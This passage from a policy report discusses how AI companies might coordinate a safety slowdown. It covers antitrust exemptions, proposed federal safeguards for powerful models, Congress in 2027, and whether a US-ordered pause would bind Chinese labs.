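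The AI companies also want more than this bill offers, and have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some lawyers doubt that they need one. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still left open whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. On 3 December the Justice Department announced new AI guidance, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes, which is a separate issue.

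Government-ordered limits would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. They would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pause. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed minimum federal safeguards for powerful models, and Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but it isn't yet clear what they will do about AI.

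An American order to pause would not bind Chinese labs, and if Meserole is right about how far behind they are, a pause of more than about six months could let them catch up. Within the United States, an order would work better than a voluntary agreement when there are many developers. A tenth developer would give inspectors one more company to check, but that company could not block the pause by refusing to sign.
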